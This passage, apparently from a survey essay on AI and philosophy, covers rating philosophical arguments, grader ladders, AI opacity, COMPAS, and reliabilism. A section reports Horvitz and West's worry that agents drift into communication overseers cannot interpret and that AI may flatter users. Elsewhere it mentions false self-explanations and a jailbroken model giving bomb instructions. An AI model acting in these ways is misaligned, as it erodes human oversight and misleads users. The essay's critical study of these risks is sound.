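The journal's editor also described the publication as an experiment. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal decided later that month not to accept AI-authored work again. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that *Ethics*, another leading journal, refuses AI-authored submissions because AI tools cannot take responsibility for what they write. That reason would apply equally to an excellent paper, so the policy is not a judgment of quality.

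The first *AI Philosophy Competition*, now under way, is a better test. Its organizers asked for primarily AI-generated essays, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. The deadline was October 31, 2026, and the judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, are due to announce the results at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) points out that the panel leans toward fairly technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better. A good result might not carry over to less technical questions, such as what makes a friendship valuable.

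### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, propose that judges mark a philosophy essay by its argument rather than its conclusion, since judges who disagree about free will, for example, can't agree on which conclusion is right. Two people may disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. They can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is irrelevant if the utilitarian has said she is discussing finite cases.

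Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short philosophical texts and rated each one on criteria such as how central its target was and how successfully it attacked that target. One of the texts claims to refute the view, usually credited to David Hume, that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". It starts from the supposed facts that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that everything she believes is true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

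One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it even if Bertie had no such duty. A better critique is that the "ought" comes in with the second premise. If all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, three human raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and praised it as a focused, devastating objection.

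To compare models, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same text and checked whether each model ranked them in the same order as the main human rater. The penalty for reversing a pair was the difference between the two human scores, so if the human gave 0.9 and 0.2, the penalty was 0.7. Over 856 pairs, random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model they tested, averaged 0.080, and GPT-4o, from the year before, averaged 0.146.

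Cooper and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with people using a second measure, the error in individual ratings. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. In autumn 2025, the best model was a worse judge than these people, but not hopelessly worse. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, since generally more capable models tended to do better.

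The human raters also checked how well they agreed with one another. Four of them rated the same 52 critiques separately, and two others rated some of those critiques. The group then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. One of those depended on how convincing raters found a thought experiment. In another case, raters largely agreed about how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct.

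That supports the idea that people can judge philosophical arguments without first settling the questions. But the raters were a small group of colleagues, and a different group might have agreed less, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. Raters may also agree because they share a blind spot, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that an argument is good.

### Would AI matter as much as writing?

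In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros ask readers to imagine that all books, articles and notebooks vanished. Philosophers would lose most of their predecessors' work, because writing lets them argue with people who are dead or whom they have never met. Clay and Ontiveros think AI tools could have an effect on philosophy comparable to that of writing. They set aside whether a machine could be a philosopher.

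Some of the proposed tools are modest, such as a program that reads a draft and suggests literature its author has missed. Others would simulate a philosopher, so that someone could ask what Philippa Foot would say about an argument. The Dennett experiment gives students who use such a tool reason to worry about mistaking its answer for Foot's. The most ambitious tool would store thousands of philosophical statements and work out what follows from them. Given "there could be a physical copy of me that is not conscious" and "if so, eliminative materialism is false", it would conclude that eliminative materialism is false. It couldn't determine whether such a copy is possible, which is what philosophers disagree about.

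Their argument has three main steps:

1. Philosophers with these tools would be much better at finding literature, objections and errors, and at producing new ideas and arguments.
2. Philosophers who are better at these things are more likely to reach philosophical truths, or at least to get further toward them.
3. Philosophy progresses when philosophers do either.

The first step is plausible, but the phrase "get further toward them" is a problem because Clay and Ontiveros count activities like those in the first step as stages on the way to truth. If finding more objections is already progress, then a tool that finds objections brings progress by definition, though it may not bring us closer to truth. A philosopher who learns of ten new objections to her view may give up a false theory, or she may write ten replies and keep it. Even with about 2,500 years of writing, philosophers still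 disagree about free will.

### Graders who each assess a slightly better philosopher

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, goes further and considers AI systems that would find the answers themselves. The essay is a guest post for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Bentham's Bulldog personally estimates a chance of about 60 percent that people could in principle build systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but gives no date.

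One reason for optimism is that humans apparently acquired some philosophical insight even though evolution selected our ancestors for having children. Most of us think we know, for example, that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with fake memories in place, although no experiment could prove it. Developers could aim for philosophical insight directly when they build an AI system. The comparison is weaker for disputed questions, because it is unclear whether people know the answers, and those are the questions people would want an AI system to answer.

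One of the post's two main proposals is an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to improve the systems until they are somewhat better at philosophy than their graders. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders at every stage judge skill and try to ignore whether they like the conclusion.

The ladder works only if a grader can recognize philosophy better than its own. People often can. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, argued brilliantly about personal identity, though they could not have written his books.

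Claude Opus 4's verdict on the Aunt Dahlia critique is a small example of how this can fail. A model trained to please that grader would learn to write confident critiques that attack the wrong premise. If it then became a grader, it would pass the mistake on. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of rewarding a real improvement, and one mistake spoiled everything after it, a ladder of 20 steps would succeed about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Later graders might catch an earlier mistake, which would improve the odds, but they would have learned what counts as a mistake from the graders who made it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a related problem, in which language models that rewarded their own moral arguments became more decisive but also more pliable.

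The ladder could also fail even if every grader did the job perfectly. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. Grading by skill would then produce excellent defenders of both theories and give no reason to choose between them. Cooper and colleagues' raters could agree about arguments because they set the conclusions aside, but someone at the top of the ladder still has to choose a conclusion.

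The post suggests building several ladders and trusting the answers they agree on. That would help if the systems had learned independently. But if they all learned from the same human writing, they might agree on a prejudice that most of the writers shared. A language model trained only on ancient Greek texts would probably have readily defended slavery, and training ten such models would not have corrected this.

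### Reasoning methods with a good record

The post's other proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build many very capable AI systems and give each one its own rules for forming beliefs, which the post calls an "epistemic constitution". One system might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general theories. Developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the sciences and forecasting. Finally, they would ask the system with the best record, or a mixture of the best few, philosophical questions whose answers can't be checked.

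This assumes that the best way to reason about checkable questions is also the best way to reason about uncheckable ones. A system whose rules favored simple theories over intuitions might do very well in physics, where experiments have overturned many intuitions about space and time. But if a surgeon could save five dying patients by secretly killing a sixth and sharing out the organs, the same system might apply the simple principle of saving as many lives as possible and approve the killing, which nearly everyone feels would be wrong.

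Its success in physics is no reason to accept that verdict. Physicists can discard an intuition when a measurement contradicts it, but no measurement shows that the feeling about the surgeon is wrong. Some philosophers think such feelings are the main evidence in ethics.

The record might not distinguish between the candidates. Suppose two systems follow the same rules about everything except moral intuitions, which one trusts and the other discounts. They would get identical scores on proofs, experiments and forecasts, but give opposite answers about the surgeon. Similarly, the bank's three rules and its network agreed about Ben, but disagreed when someone asked about a case outside the record.

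Cooper and colleagues' results give evidence both for and against Shulman's assumption. Models that are better in general also tended to judge philosophical arguments better, which suggests that some skill carries over. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1's average score, from 0.090 to 0.086 (lower is better), and worsened Claude Sonnet 4's, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, and that it doesn't generalize well to philosophy. If they are right, choosing systems by their success on checkable questions could select for the wrong skill.

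Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges most of these dangers, and says that an answer in ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with. The post replies that if we can't trust systems with excellent records elsewhere to do philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of the answers. That may be true, but it is a reason to doubt that anyone can be sure, and no reason to think the method works.

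### A map for human thinkers

In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a prize-winning essay from a competition on the AI Impacts website, Max Noichl thinks AI should help people do philosophy instead of doing it for them. Noichl takes this aim from Immanuel Kant's phrase about "orienting oneself in thinking". Noichl pictures philosophy as a huge net of connected arguments, in which accepting or denying one premise opens some positions and closes others. Each philosopher adds a little to the net in an essay, and nobody sees the whole.

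Noichl doubted that the models of 2024 could produce philosophy worth reading. In his tests they repeated clichés, lost track of long arguments and struggled to apply a form of argument to an unfamiliar subject. He also complained that they couldn't reliably say which European countries begin with "Q". He reports in a footnote that a newer model, while checking his draft for typos, pointed out that there are no such countries. His doubts are based on systems that later ones have far surpassed, at least in mathematics. His proposal doesn't depend on these doubts, because it uses only what the models of 2024 could already do.

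As a trial, Noichl had GPT-4o read 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI. For each paper, the model recorded the positions the author discussed, a definition of each, and a score from −1 (rejects the position) to 1 (accepts it). This produced 6,059 distinct positions. Another program then drew a map that places papers close together if they discuss similar themes and take similar sides. John Searle's "Chinese room" argument says that following a program is not enough for understanding a language. In one region of the map, the argument's supporters form a group near its opponents.

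People are in a good position to judge this kind of work. GPT-4o also recorded the passage that showed where each author stood, so a reader who suspects a mistake can check the passage. Noichl finds the map's overall structure sensible but gives no error rate. The map also doesn't show which side is right about the Chinese room. Noichl would say that this isn't its purpose, since a map is meant to help people who intend to work through the arguments themselves.

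### A true answer that nobody can follow

Suppose an AI system correctly states that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do, but the argument for this is too long and strange for any person ever to follow. Would philosophy have advanced?

Clay and Ontiveros measure progress by the truths that philosophers know, so an AI system's answer about free will might count as progress even if philosophers could not work it out for themselves. Most of us know how far away the Sun is because astronomers have told us. If philosophers had equally good grounds for trusting the system, they would know something new about free will. Mathematicians likewise count the four-color theorem as part of mathematics, although nobody has taken in its whole proof.

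This view is most convincing when people have to act. Farmers and lawmakers decide every day how much an animal's pain matters compared with a person's interests, and a mistake could mean suffering for billions of animals. If people had good reason to think a system had found the right answer, it would be hard to justify ignoring that answer until they could follow the argument. Bentham's Bulldog has such decisions in mind, and for them it makes sense to care more about the answer than about who understands it.

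But many philosophers think of their subject as something people do. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), a post on Leiter Reports, the philosopher Dan Kaufman complains that colleagues at leading universities have forgotten that philosophy is a "Socratic exercise". He says they sit alone with a chatbot when they could talk to two dozen other philosophers. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates grants that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travelers as well as a man who knows the road, but he values knowledge more because people tend to lose correct opinions when they have not worked out the reasons for them.

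A philosopher who accepted "yes, people can act freely" on the system's authority would be in a worse position than the guide. She couldn't say whether the answer covers someone acting under hypnosis, or an addict who hates his addiction, and understanding something means being able to answer new questions of this kind. It wouldn't even be clear what she had learned, because much of the dispute about free will is over what "free" means. Mathematicians didn't have this problem with the four-color theorem, because they knew exactly what it claimed before anyone proved it.

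The system could do better by saying what it means. Suppose it answered that a person acts freely if she would have acted differently had she seen a good reason to. People could apply this to the hypnotized man and the addict, look for cases where it seems wrong, and ask what it implies about punishment. They would understand the theory, though not why it is true. Philosophy would still have gained something, since people have often learned from theories whose authors argued for them poorly.

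So the two views disagree most about a verdict given without reasons. Such a verdict may be very useful to people who need it for a decision, but philosophers could do little with it except repeat it.

### How would anyone know that it was true?

The example assumed that the answer was true. Real philosophers would have to find out whether it was, and a program like Lean would give them limited help. It could confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the argument about Aunt Dahlia would pass that test. People reject that argument because of what its second premise means, and they need to understand the premise to see the problem.

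Researchers have proposed letting two AI systems argue against each other while a person judges the debate. The judge needs to follow only the points in dispute, not the whole argument. Cooper and colleagues note that this method has a known weakness, which may be worse in philosophy than elsewhere. A long argument can contain an error that the opposing system cannot pin down, and the judge would then see nothing wrong.

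Readers who cannot check an argument rely on what they know about its source. Schwitzgebel argues, in a post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), that an expert's decision to write something is itself evidence that it deserves attention. One reader replied that when a human author is hard to follow, they assume the passage makes sense and will be worth the effort, but that in their experience of reading Claude's prose, they lack that confidence.

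This evidence can change. If a system's difficult passages regularly proved worth the effort, readers would have reason to persevere with the next one, as they do with Kant. But such evidence can come only from passages that somebody eventually understood. Another commenter asks whether people should refuse to read a convincing AI-written solution to the problem of consciousness. They should not refuse, but the solution can convince only readers who can follow it.

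People might also use the answer as a clue and look for a shorter argument of their own, as mathematicians do with long proofs. Mathematicians usually fail to find an argument for a false answer, because a false statement has no correct proof. But philosophers have already found ingenious arguments on both sides of the free will debate, so anyone told the answer could soon produce an argument for it, whether or not it was right.

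## Should people accept that some systems will stay unexplained?

Someone who accepts a machine's answer about free will without being able to follow the reasoning behind it has stopped trying to understand, at least for now. Several writers think people should learn to live with AI systems in roughly this way, but they disagree about what people would be accepting.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that predicts which patients will get worse overnight. It is usually right, but nobody can say how it works. Dr. Adams accepts this because she expects researchers to explain the program within a few years. Dr. Baker thinks people will never understand AI of this kind. Dr. Chen thinks the difficulty comes from the human body, which is so intricate that any equally accurate program would be just as hard to understand.

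The hospital should act differently depending on who is right. If Adams is right, it should support the research and use the program carefully until the results come in. If Baker is right, that research will never fully explain the program, but a simpler kind of program might work instead. If Chen is right, no simpler program will predict as well, and the hospital has to choose between good predictions and predictions it can explain.

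*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about soldiers, draws part of this distinction by separating systems that are opaque only in practice from those that are opaque in principle. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), on the global politics of AI, sides with Baker and calls opacity "a structural and enduring property" of large networks. Its main evidence is that no explanation of a network is both faithful and simple enough to follow. That is true of today's methods, but nobody has proved that better ones are impossible.

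The physicist Matthew Schwartz also sides with Baker, and doesn't seem to mind. He thinks the wish to understand AI will become increasingly hard to satisfy, and that it is short-sighted and reflects an "anthropocentric bias". But a doctor's wish for an explanation she can follow isn't a bias toward human beings, because she has to decide how to treat the patient and can only rely on her own understanding to do it.

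### Weinberger's argument that the world is the black box

Chen's view has a defender in David Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, a former philosophy professor who writes about technology. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Explanations are tools that people make for particular purposes, so nothing guarantees that everything has one.
2. Some machine learning models work even though nobody can say how.
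3. At least some of them work because they have captured complexity that exists in the world.
4. So the world itself is the black box.

He illustrates the first step with a coin dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. To predict exactly how long it will fall, a physicist would have to account for the air that nearby pigeons stir up and the pull of distant stars. Nobody needs that much accuracy, and an explanation only has to be accurate enough for the task.

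People never explain most events, such as a restaurant running out of eggplant parmigiana or a leaf landing on one particular spot on a path. Weinberger says such events have definite causes, but the causes are too many and too entangled for people to trace, so people call the events accidents and stop thinking about them. Machine learning can do surprisingly well with these events because it combines large numbers of weak relationships.

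In an earlier essay for Aeon, *Our world is a black box*, Weinberger imagines a pattern of veins in the eye that predicts arthritis, but only if 50 other facts in the patient's health record have the right values, which also depend on one another. A doctor could not learn this as a rule and apply it to her patients, so she would have to run the model.

According to the essay, people can treat such a model's opacity as a drawback they tolerate for useful predictions, or as a sign of what the world is like. By 2023 Weinberger clearly prefers the second view. When people say "We don't know how it works", he wants them to pay more attention to the fact that it works. He hopes this will make them less arrogant about their general laws and more interested in particular cases. He admits how far this goes beyond his evidence, and calls his closing claim, that people would be better for embracing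 the unknown, an "unsupported and irresponsible opinion".

He still thinks interpretability research should continue and can be a powerful weapon against bias. He compares himself to someone who wants to preserve the wilderness but has nothing against eco-friendly houses. He also grants that some things seem inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet.

Weinberger's comparison of explanations with tools doesn't support his claim that inexplicability is a property of the universe. He says that being explicable is no more a property of the universe than being edible is. That seems right, since grass is edible for cows and not for people. But then being inedible isn't a property of the universe either. If explanations are tools, whether something is inexplicable must also depend on who wants to explain it and why, just as opacity does.

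Some of Weinberger's accidents may also be explainable, even though nobody has explained them. If the restaurant lost money every time the eggplant ran out, the owner would look through the evening's orders and might find that a party of twelve had come in at seven. Weinberger himself says that people rarely have any incentive to explain such things, which is different from being unable to.

### Three rules that match COMPAS

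The argument depends most on the claim that opaque models work because they have captured complexity in the world. This looks doubtful in Rudin's example of COMPAS, a system American courts use to predict new arrests. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, which considers only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. CORELS, a machine learning program that searches data for if-then patterns, produced these rules, and a judge can read them in a few seconds.

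The company that sells COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so a judge who can't explain a COMPAS score has learned nothing about how complicated crime is. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers used a simple public model instead. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for systems opaque only to their users, and the opacity of COMPAS seems to be largely of this kind.

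The extra factors even do some harm. Suppose the people who fill in the survey get 1 percent of the entries wrong, independently of one another. The chance that a survey with 130 entries contains no mistake is then

0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27

so about 73 percent of the surveys contain at least one. Rudin says that such mistakes have sometimes determined whether a person got bail. She also notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges don't know this. With three rules on a card in front of them, they would see at once what the model leaves out.

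Weinberger could reply that two equally accurate tools may be equally bad. Whether a released prisoner offends again may depend on a job offer or a chance meeting with an old friend, and perhaps neither tool captures much of this. In that case COMPAS doesn't really "work", so it doesn't count against him. This is a fair reply, but he would then have to accept that a model's opacity is not by itself evidence about the world. Before Chen blames the human body for the hospital's opaque program, somebody should test whether a short list of rules does clearly worse on the same patients.

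Rudin would expect the short list to do well if the hospital's data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. She says that with such data there is often no significant difference between complex models and simple ones. She once worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by reading its models, which exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

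Even if the short list did worse, this would not settle the matter, because there may be a simple model nobody has thought of. The modular addition network's task was only addition on a dial, so the network was hard to understand because of how training had arranged its weights.

Rudin's finding does not directly apply to language models. Her claim is mainly about structured data, and she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images. Text, like images, does not come as a table of meaningful measurements, and nobody has written a short set of rules that can do what a language model does. Weinberger's case is therefore stronger for language models. They have to handle an enormous number of loosely related facts, like those about clowns and balloons, and much of their complexity probably reflects those facts.

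Some of a model's complexity comes from how it was trained rather than from the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers by a roundabout method, although the one children learn at school would work. People can accept that language is complicated without accepting every complication that training happens to produce.

### Studying machines as biologists study animals

Samuel Arbesman made a milder proposal in *Overcomplicated* (2016). He argued that people were already building technologies they did not fully understand, and that they should study them as biologists study living things. Biologists describe one organ or behavior at a time, without waiting for a theory of the whole animal, and they expect exceptions.

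Arbesman thinks glitches are especially useful. Geneticists often find out what a gene does by looking at what goes wrong in animals that lack it. Similarly, when a puzzle got Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin giving instructions for a bomb, the failure helped researchers see how the model comes to refuse such requests.

A little more than ten years after the book, Arbesman is pleased that AI companies now talk this way. He quotes the Anthropic researchers who compare language models to organisms because in both cases a simple process has produced intricate mechanisms. He also quotes OpenAI's remark that AI is "grown more than designed". He still believes that human brains have profound limits, so he agrees with Baker up to a point, but a biologist who accepts such limits still has plenty to do.

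An important limit of the comparison is that companies decide what to build, while biologists have to take animals as they evolved. Arbesman himself cites an anonymous Reddit poster whose employer had told staff to leave all programming to AI agents. A year later, according to the poster, there was about three times as much code, and nobody could explain how most of it worked. If the story is true, the managers chose this over having less code that somebody had read.

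Animals also stay the same long enough for people to study them. A biologist can spend her whole career on one species of fruit fly, but AI companies release new models every few months. By the time researchers have described a mechanism in one model, most users may have moved on to another.

For discoveries that people cannot follow at all, Arbesman suggested *naches*, a Yiddish word for the pride parents take in their children's achievements. People could feel this pride when the machines they built discover something. His graduate adviser, Steven Strogatz, who feared the end of insight in mathematics, was unimpressed, as far as Arbesman remembers. Arbesman now wonders whether he himself was "too glib". People left with only naches would no longer take part in discovery. He still thinks naches is a better response than fear or worship, because it keeps people in some kind of relationship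 with the machines.

One of his readers objected that parents are proud partly because they raised the child, and would have less to be proud of if the child had been a genius from the start. But people have done a good deal to raise AI systems, by writing most of the training text and designing the training process. A bigger problem with the comparison is that parents can be proud of a daughter's thesis without reading it because her examiners have read it. Hardly anyone had understood the proofs in OpenAI's 722 papers when it released them.

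### Does interpretation need someone who means something?

*The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) proposes applying hermeneutics, the art of interpretation first developed for poems and sacred texts, to machines. Demichelis says people cannot determine exactly why a network produced a particular result, so they can only interpret how it works. On this view, just as readers keep finding new questions to ask of an old book, people continue working to understand a machine for as long as they use it.

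Demichelis borrows a distinction from the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. *Explaining* a castle means saying what materials and techniques its builders used, while *understanding* it means saying why they wanted a castle in that place at that time, which requires history. Understanding an AI system requires history too. Suppose the bank's network gives low scores to everyone from one part of the city. An engineer can find by testing that the address lowers the score, but it takes someone who knows the city to say that banks refused to lend there for decades, so few residents could build a good credit record.

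People can interpret a network's weights even though nobody meant anything by them. Readers of a poem usually assume that the poet meant something by it, but scientists interpret many things that carry no intended message. Demichelis gives the example of the famous picture of a black hole, which researchers constructed from the data of eight radio telescopes. In the bank's case, the bankers who refused the loans did have reasons, and a historian can interpret what they did without attributing reasons to the network.

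The answer is less clear when people ask the machine itself for an explanation. In *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes*, the sociologist Elena Esposito argues that people don't have to understand opaque algorithms and should instead control them as partners in communication. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, she adds that a system can be explainable without being transparent. She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who pointed out that people communicate all the time without seeing into one another's minds. On this approach, an applicant could keep asking the bank's system questions until its answers made sense to her, as she would with a clerk.

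An answer can make sense and still be false, as Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59 was. A clerk can also give a false reason, but a court can question him, look at his emails and punish him for lying. The applicant needs answers that somebody has tested on the system more than a partner who means what it says, though a conversation may be a good way to find out what to test.

The hermeneutic proposal is also less useful where explanations can be tested. Two readings of a poem can both be worth keeping, but Ben, the refused loan applicant, needs to know whether his missed payment or his overdraft counted against him. An experiment on the network can settle that. Interpretation is more useful for questions of history and purpose, where no such experiment is available.

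### A chance that may not last

In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, argue that people should not settle for systems they don't understand. *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, lists the three trends that worry them. AI systems increasingly help to design other AI systems, working in a space of possibilities that people find hard to picture. They also increasingly communicate with one another. Finally, they are learning so much about human behavior that they may come to understand people better than people understand them.

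Horvitz and West fear that agents which mostly talk to other agents will drift away from human language and reasoning. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* explains their term "interactional opacity" as behavior that stays coherent among the agents but becomes hard for people to interpret. Horvitz and West want researchers to study such groups of agents and encourage forms of communication that people can follow. They also propose that any system that contributes to its own development should produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine.

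This is why timing matters to them. If systems that nobody understands design their successors, generation after generation, people may lose the chance to insist on understandable designs. Insisting should be easier while people still do much of the designing.

Their remedies are weaker than their diagnosis. A system could give a false explanation of its own design, and people can examine it for a long time without noticing the error. Requiring agents to write to each other in plain English should be easier, but plain English can also mislead people, as chains of thought sometimes do.

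Horvitz and West are more convincing about AI's effects on people. Liu reports their warning that AI systems may increasingly tell people what they expect to hear, while people gradually lose their curiosity and their habit of doubting. Techedt's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping* also reports their concern about a growing gap between progress in AI and human understanding. The two scientists therefore think that, besides monitoring how systems behave, people have to notice how the systems change human goals and judgments, and stay able and willing to question the systems.

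Horvitz and West do contradict Weinberger about what happens when people accept inexplicability. Weinberger expects them to become more humble and attentive, while Horvitz and West expect people who get used to it to stop asking questions. Weinberger also worries that the public will hear only that opacity is a failure to be overcome, whereas Horvitz and West think people can still overcome much of it if they make that a priority. Both sides want interpretability research to continue, and the editorial's argument does not depend on whether the world is a black box.

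The history of COMPAS supports Horvitz and West. Rudin wrote in 2018 that evidence that simple models were equally accurate had not changed the courts' move toward proprietary ones. This could happen without anyone believing that crime was inexplicable, because judges and officials had got used to scores they couldn't explain. Accepting that a system is unexplained can also keep it that way, because if hospitals stop asking how their programs work, companies have little reason to find out.

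### Learning from accidents

According to Weinberger, people usually call something an accident to stop wondering why it happened. Air-crash investigators keep looking for the cause, reasoning backward from flight recorders and, often, reassembled wreckage. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) worries that language models will make this kind of work harder. When a model contributes to a disaster, investigators may be able to show that its output was to blame, but not which instructions or internal states produced it. They then have much less to go on in preventing the next disaster.

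Schliesser says that language models have nothing like a flight recorder, and he wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost. He seems too pessimistic. Investigators cannot repeat a plane crash, but engineers who have kept the model, the instructions and a record of the random choices can often repeat a model's failure as many times as they like, changing one thing at a time. One of Schliesser's readers similarly says that people can explore a model's odd behavior with further test questions.

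But they do have to keep the records. Another reader, who works in operations research, complains that AI companies change their products without warning users, so the version that failed may no longer be available. If an agent was working on live websites, it may also be impossible to recreate what it saw.

Investigators who can reproduce a failure may still be unable to explain it, but they can sometimes act without a full explanation. Schliesser quotes his teacher George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, who observed that if investigators cannot rule out a factor as the cause of a crash, that can be reason enough to guard against it. This works for airplanes because they have a limited number of parts to suspect. But any phrase in a long set of instructions might have caused a language model's failure, and nobody can guard against every phrase.

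A third reader, D. S. Battistoli, recalls Amazon's attempt to have an AI system learn what to look for in job applicants. The system learned from the company's own hiring record, which favored men, and marked down résumés with terms referring to women. According to Battistoli, Amazon knew roughly what in the data caused this, but repeated retraining did not fix it, and the company finally dropped the project. Its partial understanding of the failure was enough for it to stop using the system but not to repair it.

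The philosopher Kenny Easwaran objected that people who rely on language models are in much the same position as people who rely on human experts, who are opaque too. Schliesser agrees and says this is part of his argument. Governments have spent centuries building audits, courts and professions to manage people whose work they cannot follow step by step. When something goes wrong, an auditor can ask the officials what they did. The officials may lie or forget, but everyone has long experience of people doing both. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, and Schliesser sees no institutions on the way that could make up for that lack.

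He could agree with Weinberger that the world is a black box and still want a flight recorder, because he explicitly sets aside whether opacity comes from physical reality or from somebody's decision about costs and benefits. Weinberger admits in a footnote that when cars collide, "the question of responsibility is not so easily avoided." His Aeon essay begins with such a collision, a highway pile-up in which one car escapes with a bent fender while another bursts into flames. Weinberger may be right that nobody can explain details like these, but the police can still find out that the drivers were going too fast in fog. By his own standard, that explanation is accurate enough for deciding where to lower the speed limit.

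## What can justify relying on a system without an explanation, and when is one owed?

The hospital with the unexplained program has to decide tonight whether to act on its warnings. It can't put off the decision until it knows whether Dr. Adams, Dr. Baker or Dr. Chen is right about the prospects of explaining the program. The program's record may be a good enough reason to use it, but the hospital may still owe its patients an explanation.

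### Reliability in place of an explanation

Most people can't say how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing there is a cup on the table when they see one. According to reliabilism, a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, compares such a process to a good espresso machine. Unlike a bad machine that happens to make one good espresso, a good machine is likely to make another tomorrow.

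In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this to computer simulations, accepting that most are essentially opaque to people. They argue that if a scientist believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it, her belief is justified, even though she could never follow all the steps. They call this view computational reliabilism.

In Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to have checked that it is. Durán and Formanek think this leaves out much of what scientists do, so they add that anyone who calls a method reliable has to give reasons. They name four sources of such reasons:

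1. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
2. Robustness analysis checks whether quite different models give the same result, as when Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy.
3. A history of successes and failures shows how well such methods have worked before.
4. Experts can judge the simulation, though an expert's opinion alone is weak evidence.

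These sources have to be reliable too. If a faulty random-number program places the starting counters in Schelling's model of segregation, the model's results are worthless. Someone has to check that program, and the check must itself be justified. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. In practice it usually ends with methods that people have tested in many other ways, such as arithmetic and measurement.

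Verification helps much less with a neural network. Engineers can check a simulation against equations that someone wrote down beforehand, but nobody wrote down what the hospital's network should compute. They can confirm that the computer multiplies correctly, but that is little evidence that the network is right about the patients. The case for the network therefore depends more on validation.

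Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and warns that a good test score is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. Durán reports that it was right about 95 percent of the time. Strictly speaking, the figure means that, given one photograph from each group, the network ranks the two correctly about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original result reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

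Durán says that this network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal. Besides technical performance, he wants evidence of good scientific practice and scrutiny by a community of researchers. He also argues that knowing which facial measurements the network used would not justify the belief, because it would only explain how the network arrived at its output.

He is right about the network, but his verdict seems to conflict with his definition, which calls an algorithm reliable if most of its outputs are true. A network that was right about 95 percent of all people would seem to qualify. A better objection is that success with these photographs is weak evidence that the network would classify other people accurately. About 40 percent of the photographs showed people from the criminal group. Suppose the network were used in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom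 are criminals. If it correctly classified 95 percent of the criminals and 95 percent of everyone else, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so about 84 percent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

Durán also gives too little credit to examining how a system works, since an explanation can itself be evidence about reliability. Researchers who learned that an image classifier used snow to recognize wolves had reason to doubt that it would recognize a wolf in a meadow, even before they tested it on one.

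### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

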